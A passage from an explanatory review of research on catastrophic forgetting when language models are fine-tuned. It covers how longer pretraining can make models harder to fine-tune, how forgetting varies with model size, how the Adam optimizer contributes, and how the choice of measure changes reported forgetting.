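This is a strong argument for matching models on what they have learned. It is weaker evidence about size, because all the runs used one 7-billion-parameter model and the claim about larger models is an inference. Differences in learning probably don't explain all of the difference in forgetting between BLOOMZ models either, since the two largest reached almost the same scores on most of the new tasks. The line also doesn't prove Kalajdzievski's suggestion that forgetting is unavoidable with ordinary fine-tuning, since the two Qwen runs above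 learned about equally well but forgot very different amounts.

How much a model appears to forget also depends on the measure, because a small drop in accuracy can hide much larger changes in its answers. In one of Kalajdzievski's tests, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions. Some of the changed answers were corrections, and others replaced one wrong answer with another.

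### When longer pretraining backfires

More pretraining usually makes a model better at predicting text, but it can make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found this in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). The model's developers pretrained it on 3 trillion tokens, about 150 times the amount given by a common rule for training the best model with a fixed amount of computing.

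The developers had also released versions saved earlier in pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these on a dataset of conversations, using the learning rate that gave each version its best score at following instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining did better on every test. Afterwards, the 3-trillion-token version did no better than one with half as much pretraining. Compared with the 2.3-trillion-token version, it scored up to 3% lower at following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions.

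The learning rate falls during pretraining, so these saved versions had also stopped at different learning rates. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

The first experiment added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models.

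If longer pretraining makes a model forget more during fine-tuning, the forgetting can cancel the benefit of the extra pretraining. As an invented example, suppose a model has a loss of 3.4 after pretraining on 32 billion tokens, and fine-tuning raises it to 3.5. After 128 billion tokens its loss is 3.3, but the same fine-tuning raises it to 3.6, which is worse than the 3.5 it reached with less pretraining.

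Springer and colleagues analyse a simple linear network to explain why sensitivity grows. During pretraining, this network learns the components of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a component of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss, but noise in the weights can then distort that component as well. With $d$ dimensions and noise of variance $\gamma^2$, learning the component changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

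$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma).$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a component of strength 2 can lower the noisy network's loss by up to 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. The weak components that the network learns last are therefore useful only if the noise in the weights is small. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments with noise suggest that something similar happens in them.

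Even when the researchers chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each new task, for four of six datasets longer pretraining eventually made the small models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning. For two of the six, it made them worse at the new task.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such fall when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model might show one after longer pretraining.

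Marek and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison of model sizes, because they trained all their models to the same loss on the new text. Among models that also had the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Models of the same size forgot more when they were pretrained for longer. Marek and colleagues attribute both results to spare capacity. However, the larger models needed less text to reach the same pretraining loss, so part of their advantage may come from shorter pretraining. Replay affected forgetting more than size did.

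Longer pretraining increased forgetting in these studies but reduced it in the image experiments. One likely reason is that Ramasesh and colleagues mostly tested whether a network kept a task it had learned after pretraining, whereas Springer and colleagues and Marek and colleagues tested whether it kept what it had learned during pretraining.

It therefore matters whether a model is stronger because it is larger or because it was trained on more data. Developers often make small models stronger by training them for longer, since small models are cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues cite some trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model may score higher than a larger one on benchmarks but be riskier to fine-tune.

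### Measurements from 2026

The widest range of sizes comes from Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, who trained models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured how much the loss on English text and code rose:

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.10 |

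Han and colleagues warn that the largest models may have forgotten little because they were trained on so little new text for their size. Extending training from 40 to 160 million tokens raised measured forgetting from 0.24 to 0.31 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 for the largest.

That doesn't quite rule out an effect of size. After 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had been trained on nearly as much Korean per parameter as the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table, yet it had forgotten about a third less. But its learning rate was lower, which could explain the difference. The table is still a relevant comparison for someone with a fixed amount of Korean text, although it doesn't match the models on how well they learned Korean.

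Much of this forgetting came from the way Adam, the standard training algorithm, scales its updates. Each update makes every token that didn't come next slightly less likely. Many English tokens rarely appear in Korean text, so their output weights get the same tiny push over and over, and Adam enlarges small but consistent pushes into full-sized steps. When the researchers damped these steps in the output layer, forgetting fell by 45% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and by 65% in the largest, and both learned Korean as well as before. The larger models evidently had the same problem, even though they had forgotten less.

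Results for newer models are less consistent. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 and Gemma models kept more of the answers they originally got right, and treats this as a trend within each family. But *CapTrack* found no consistent link between size and forgetting in seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, after training on legal and medical material. All seven used the same settings, which may have suited some better than others, and the comparison didn't control for what each had learned.

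*CapTrack* also covers much more than test accuracy. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly better on general knowledge and instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A study that tested only general knowledge and instruction following would have found no forgetting in this model.

Different studies also teach different tasks, which alone could lead them to report very different amounts of forgetting for the same model. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations*, fine-tuned two versions of OLMo-7B on many tasks separately and measured forgetting on thousands of old examples. They gave each new task a number for how much forgetting it causes, and each old example a number for how easily the model forgets it. The product of these two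 numbers explained 65% of the variation in forgetting for one version and 74% for the other.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), six models, including several from the Llama 3 family, trained on newer text to update their knowledge. Their average scores on older facts mostly held steady or rose. Yet even the models that learned most readily got 9–16% of the older true-or-false questions wrong that they had previously got right, though some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses. The models that corrected the most answers also lost the most correct ones, and no setting gave large gains with almost no losses. Ranking these models only by the answers they lost would therefore favour the ones that had learned least.
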